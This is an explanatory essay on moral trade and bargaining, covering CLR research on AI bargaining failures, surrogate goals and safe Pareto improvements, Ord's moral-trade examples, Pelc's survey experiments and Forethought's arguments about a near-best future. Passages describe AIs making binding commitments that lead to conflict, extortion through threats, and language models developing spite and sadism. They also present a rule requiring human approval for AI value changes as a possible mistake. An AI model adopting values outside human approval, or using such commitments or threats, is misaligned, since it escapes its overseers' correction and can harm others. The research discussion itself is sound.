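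This argument is about how much harm carried-out threats could do, and it leaves open how common they would be. If Alice knew that Bob would give in, she would never have to hurt an animal, and if she knew that he wouldn't, she would have little reason to threaten him. The danger is that they misjudge each other. The Forethought researchers say that they haven't studied the subject closely and that little has been published on it, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They are also unsure whether rival groups would all accept a legal system that prevented threats, or whether it would last.

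### Bargaining between AIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since focused on how AIs might fail to cooperate. In its 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton applied ideas about bargaining and credible commitment to AI systems acting for different parties. AIs might be able to make promises that people can't. If two AIs could read each other's instructions, each could commit to cooperate only if the other had made the same commitment, which would solve the prisoner's dilemma.

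The same ability could make conflict more likely. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Both may even believe they are being fair. In the earlier case where a law caps the ecologists at 89 points, the ecologists could insist on Nash's division and the welfarists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and no agreement would satisfy both.

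A reader of the agenda objected that capable agents could solve this by sometimes refusing unfair demands. For instance, an agent that thinks half is fair could accept a demand for 60% slightly less than five times in six, so that a rival making that demand would get less than 50% on average. DiGiovanni replied that this deters only rivals who expect it. A rival who expected a softer response might already have committed to the higher demand.

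The centre's researchers have therefore looked for ways to make failed talks less destructive. One is surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named in a blog post the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. For example, Bob could have an AI bargain for him. He could make it object to something harmless, such as the manufacture of purple bricks, slightly more than it objects to cruelty to animals. Alice only wants a concession, so she would do better to threaten to make bricks. If the talks failed, she would make them and the animals would be safe. Bob's AI would give in about as often as before, so the surrogate goal wouldn't protect his resources from extortion.

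Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Suppose each of two AIs can either demand 60% of a resource or settle for 40%. If both demand 60%, they fight a war that leaves each with 10%. They could agree to make the same demands as before, but to take 40% each and leave the rest unused whenever their demands clash. Each would then get 40% instead of 10% in a clash, without changing any other outcome and without the two having to agree on what division is fair.

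But the agreement could change what the AIs demand. When a clash meant war, an AI was better off settling for 40% if it thought its rival was more than 40% likely to demand 60%. Under the new rule, demanding 60% never brings less than 40%, so both AIs may always do it and waste a fifth of the resource each time. The improvement is safe only if they choose their demands as if a clash still meant war. DiGiovanni expects AIs to refuse to take part without some assurance of this, and considers it an open question exactly what they would require. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part, but DiGiovanni thinks some of the assumptions need further study.

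Oesterheld also proposed a form of cooperation that needs no negotiation or enforcement. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), he argued that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different values. If we decide to help other value systems, that is evidence that those agents have decided to do the same, and that some of them will help ours. The argument depends on the disputed view in decision theory that such evidence is a reason to act even though our choice can't affect theirs.

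The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists two agendas that cover most of its present work. The first is on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but worries that developers will rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The centre plans to test current models for such mistakes, explain the problem to AI companies and prepare to hand some of the research to AIs. The second is on why language models develop malicious traits such as spite and sadism. Spite matters for compromise because if two parties each count the other's gain as an equal loss, no deal can benefit both.

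### Rival AI companies

Companies that build AI are an imperfect stand-in for rival value systems, since they compete for customers and investment and their leaders may want broadly similar futures. An agreement among them to limit what their systems can do would still face some of the same problems. Each company could gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, and each would know more about its own systems than its rivals did. They would also need a measure of capability that none of them could easily manipulate, and competition law might restrict what they could agree to.

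## Moral trade in theory, in surveys and in the long-term future

Tomasik's factions bargain because each might otherwise lose everything. People who disagree about morality can make similar exchanges with much less at stake. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defined moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

In his first example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering the meat industry causes. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Either of them can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other once a year. For a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria roughly doubles her effect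 on animal suffering, since there are now two vegetarians instead of one.

Ord's second pair disagree completely about gun control. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity that is fighting a bill in Congress, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports it. A colleague points out that the two donations will roughly cancel out. Both like Oxfam, so they agree to send it the whole $2,000.

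The two planned donations don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could redirect $1,000 and still give $9,000 to gun control. The deal can also work if the two disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then believes that Christopher's $1,000 undoes only half of what hers achieves, so the two donations together are worth $500 to her cause. She should still take the deal if, in her view, a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to the gun-rights charity.

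### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes every simple deal leaves one side worse off. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve more by working together, but each would rather work alone than join the other's project. The following made-up numbers show how they could still cooperate.

| Plan | Value to the first person | Value to the second person |
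|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both work on the first person's project | 16 | 8 |
| Both work on the second person's project | 8 | 16 |
| They toss a coin for the project | 12 | 12 |
| Both work on the first person's project, and the first person redirects a donation | 13 | 13 |

They can take turns if they meet every week, or toss a coin if this is their only chance. The coin toss has an expected value of 12 for each. Any lottery that gives the first project between a 25% and a 75% chance leaves neither worse off, in expectation, than working alone.

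The last row shows a side payment. The first person gets help with her project and redirects some of her charitable giving to a cause the second person prefers. In this example, redirecting the money loses her 3 points and gains him 5. Side payments also do better than lotteries in Ord's diagram, but they require a second issue on which the two people's priorities differ.

### Duties, character and trust

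Moral trade suits consequentialists, who judge actions by their results and don't much mind who produces them. People who believe in strict duties might care far more about not eating meat themselves than about what Paul eats. Ord replies that if their duty rests on the suffering of animals, they should see at least some value in Paul causing less of it. They can't offer to break a duty in a trade, but neither of his examples requires that.

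One might also object that Paul's vegetarianism has no moral worth if he is doing it for Victoria's donation. Ord replies that societies threaten murderers with prison, which gives people a non-moral reason not to kill, and that this still seems valuable. He answers virtue ethicists with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, so Paul might become more compassionate by living as a compassionate person would. This second reply is less convincing, because Paul might get used to being kind to animals only when someone pays for it.

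Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria needs factual trust, meaning confidence that Paul is keeping to his diet when she isn't there. They could show each other receipts, or each put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheated. People who think it is always wrong to break a promise may have an advantage here, because they would keep a deal even if nobody could enforce it and cheating would not harm their reputation. Under most forms of consequentialism, someone in that position should break the deal once she had got what she wanted.

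Victoria also needs counterfactual trust, which is confidence that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Paul himself may not know whether he would have, and no contract can settle it. Measures that increase factual trust can make counterfactual trust harder. For example, a long arrangement gives both of them a reason to behave well, but the longer it lasts, the harder it is to say what Paul would have eaten without it. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest in deals that last a year or less, between friends or people of known good character.

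Moral trade could also reward bad behaviour. Someone who cares nothing for animals might start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord answers that people would stop making such offers if they strongly believed that the offers did more harm than good. But they might not find out about the harm, since the man would want to hide why he started.

### Harm to people outside the deal

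A trade can please both parties and still be bad by other people's values. For example, a colleague who thinks foreign aid is harmful would regret Rebecca and Christopher's gift to Oxfam. Ord thinks such losses are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views trade enough, especially as many trades will also please outsiders. This condition matters because if a view's supporters are few or poor, they will take part in few trades and be outsiders to most.

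If there is a correct moral view, a trade could also make the world worse by that view, even if nobody holds it. Ord considers this unlikely because our moral views probably cluster near the truth. If they pointed systematically away from it, moral education and strength of will would do harm too. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that if a correct view exists, it would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. In that case, trades that satisfy everyone's present views could still neglect most of what matters.

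### Votes, donations and debts

Politicians already make moral trades. A senator who holds the balance of power may support several government bills in return for the policy she cares about most. Voters tried something similar in the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In Ord's example, a voter in a safe state prefers Al Gore, then Ralph Nader, then George W. Bush, while a voter in a swing state prefers Nader, then Gore, then Bush. If they swap votes, Gore gains a vote in a state where it might decide the election. Nader loses nothing, because a vote in any state counts equally towards the 5% share that would qualify him for federal funding.

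Websites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let thousands of people look for partners to swap votes with. Several sites closed because their operators feared prosecution, but in 2007 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects honest vote swaps that involve no money. Since the ballot is secret, the voters had to trust each other to vote as agreed.

A company called Repledge planned to arrange trades like Rebecca and Christopher's gun-policy deal between donors to opposing presidential campaigns. In an example from Nonprofit Quarterly (2012), if Barack Obama's supporters pledged $60,000 and Mitt Romney's pledged $50,000, Repledge would send $100,000 to charity and the remaining $10,000 to Obama's campaign. Members couldn't withdraw a pledge once the payment company had put a hold on their money, which largely solved the problem of factual trust.

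Counterfactual trust was harder to secure. A Romney supporter who already meant to give $100 to a hospital could pledge it to Romney and name the hospital as his chosen charity. If an Obama supporter matched the pledge, the hospital would get its $100 as planned, and Obama would lose a donation at no cost to the Romney supporter.

Repledge never carried out a trade. Ord presumed that legal doubts had stopped it, because the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 over its request in 2012 and approval required four votes. This was probably right at the time, since Repledge (2015) told the commission in a second request that it wouldn't go ahead without a favourable opinion. Repledge got one on 9 November 2015, shortly after Ord's article came out. The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) allowed the scheme partly because Repledge would treat both candidates identically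 and announce its matching rule in advance.

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, a draft presented in January 2025, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc reports that the platform then failed to launch for lack of money. In 2012 its founder had estimated that it would cost $2 million, mostly for a credit-card payment system. Its failure is little evidence of whether donors would have used it. Ord suggests that a similar site for opposed charities could avoid election law, and that donors could set their own terms, such as cancelling each dollar against 80 cents pledged to the other side.

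Moral trade has worked better when governments and large organisations have taken part. Pelc gives the example of Conservation International, which bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in 1987 in return for protected areas in the Amazon. More than 140 such swaps have followed.

### Would people agree to a moral trade?

Pelc ran two survey experiments on moral trade in 2024. In the first, 2,244 Americans imagined that they had $100 to give to a cause on their side of an issue, and that someone else had $100 to give to the opposing side. Pelc randomly assigned each respondent to either party politics or abortion, and offered a deal in which both people would instead send their money to a charity the respondent had chosen, such as a children's hospital. About 86% accepted the deal on party politics, and 73% accepted the one on abortion.

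He then tried to make the trade less attractive. The second study ran from 1 to 4 November 2024, just before the presidential election, and included 2,139 people, all Democrats or Republicans. The money would go to public parks instead of a charity they had chosen. About 83% still agreed to the trade.

These figures are very high, but the $100 was imaginary, and it is easier to send imaginary money to a children's hospital than real money. The people most likely to donate to a political cause were also the most reluctant to trade. In the second study, 78% of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88% of moderates.

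Pelc's model of the bargain suggests a reason for their reluctance. Suppose a Democrat gives *D* dollars to her party and a Republican gives *R* dollars to his, out of $100 each, and the rest goes to parks. The result is worth

*g*(*D* − *R*) + *a*(200 − *D* − *R*)

to the Democrat, where *g* is the strength of her partisan feeling and *a* is the value she places on a dollar for parks. Let *a* be 0.5. If both give everything to their parties, she gets 0. If both honour the deal, she gets 100, however partisan she is. But if she honours it and the Republican cheats, she gets −50 when *g* is 1 and −250 when *g* is 3. Strong partisans gain as much from an honest deal as moderates do, but they lose much more if the other side cheats.

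People were about as willing to trade with a strongly committed opponent (83% accepted) as with a moderate one (82%). Pelc had expected them to be more willing to trade with the strong opponent, because stopping that person's donation would be a bigger victory. He suggests that dislike of strong opponents may have cancelled the effect. But his formula doesn't include the opponent's strength of feeling, so it gives no reason to expect an effect. Keeping $100 from the Republicans is worth the same to the Democrat whoever would have donated it.

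The first study also asked people for their main reason to hesitate.

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor might not keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People shouldn't make deals over political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 136 | 155 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
| None of the above | 477 | 382 |

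People named distrust more often than any other concern, although even more chose "none of the above", probably because they liked the deal. Pelc concludes that practical worries matter more than moral ones. The evidence for this is weaker for abortion, where 329 people chose one of the two moral objections and 256 chose distrust.

### Sacred values and hostility

Before making the offer, Pelc told some people about logrolling, in which members of Congress agree to vote for each other's bills. He expected this to make moral trade seem more normal, but it made people significantly less willing to trade. This may simply be because they dislike logrolling and were reminded of it. Pelc also connects the result to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues on sacred values, which people refuse to trade off against ordinary goods. When an experiment seemed to compromise such a value,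 participants tended to reaffirm it more strongly.

The second explanation would make sense if the comparison mainly put off people who think in terms of duties. Pelc found a clear negative effect among them, −0.214 on his model's scale, and almost none among consequentialists. But that second estimate was imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.221 to 0.232), so the effect could be about as large in both groups. Ord had suggested that a currency usable only for moral services might make people less anxious about exchanging sacred values for ordinary ones.

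Pelc also tested whether a trade would make opponents like each other more. In the second study, half the participants answered questions about political tolerance and working with someone from the other party before they saw the offer, and the other half answered after hearing that their opponent had agreed to it. The second group was slightly friendlier, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, however, suggests that trading may foster tolerance. It describes two experiments with the same combined sample of about 4,300 people, so the change probably reflects a new analysis, not new data.

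Even if trade did reduce hostility, Pelc considers it second-best. Someone who likes raspberries is glad that other people prefer blueberries, because that leaves more raspberries for her, but Rebecca would rather have Christopher agree with her about guns than trade with him. Polarisation also makes trades harder to find, because as views on climate, religion and vaccines line up with party loyalty, opponents have fewer issues on which one side cares a great deal and the other doesn't mind.

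### Could trade lead to a near-best future?

Moorhouse and MacAskill hope for trades on a much larger scale. They argue that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and that most people are unlikely to discover the correct moral view and act on it. But a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, might do so and could trade for much of what it wants. They compare this minority to a multi-millionaire who longs to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because hardly anyone else wants them as much.

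Suppose most people want a pleasant, recognisably human society, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they want. Or suppose most people don't care about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it by giving up little. The few who do care could pay them to do so. Forethought expects advanced AI to make such deals easy to arrange and to provide contracts that nobody can break. These contracts would help with factual trust, but even a perfect one couldn't prove that the majority would have treated digital minds worse without the deal.

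Some groups could even share the same resources. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings that are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. If splitting the resources would give each group 50% of what it wants, and creating these beings would give each 90%, both groups should prefer to create them.

Hybrids are much harder to find when both groups value resources linearly and each has a very specific idea of how best to use them. For example, a being designed for the greatest possible bliss may have no room for wisdom. Similar values can also make trade harder. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, and no act of worship will satisfy both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

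The correct view may be linear, and its success would then depend heavily on how many resources its supporters had before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about one in a hundred of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If these altruists controlled 1% of the resources and could gain nothing from trade, they would get about 1% of the value of the best future by their values.

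Growing wealth could make this problem worse. People who are easily satisfied today may start to want galaxies for their own sake once they have everything they need. The essay notes that the same bargaining rule could therefore give very different results now and later, which is another reason to settle early.

The political system could also prevent good trades. If only a few people hold power, the correct view is less likely to have a supporter among them. Under majority rule, the majority could ban something that a minority values enormously, even if the majority cares little about it. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares this with the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who values only pleasure could argue that these bans outlaw the best goods money can buy.

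MacAskill puts the expected value of the future at about 5–10% of the best achievable, assuming humanity survives. This is an average over possible futures, not the probability of a good one. His earlier estimate, in the book *What We Owe the Future*, was below 1%. He raised it to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after further analysis. The figure is his personal judgement, and it leaves out the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which he calls "a big caveat".

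Some readers objected to this omission. The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* criticises the series the essay belongs to, *Better Futures*, for modelling the future's value as a product of factors between zero and one. Such a product can never be negative, even if people spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Negative futures matter most to someone with Tomasik's values. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely or unimportant.

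Another reader in the thread asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future if both convergence and trade will probably fall short of it. He preferred to keep improving society from where it is now. Moorhouse had already pointed out that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be much better than the present. People content with such a future have less reason to gamble on controlling everything.
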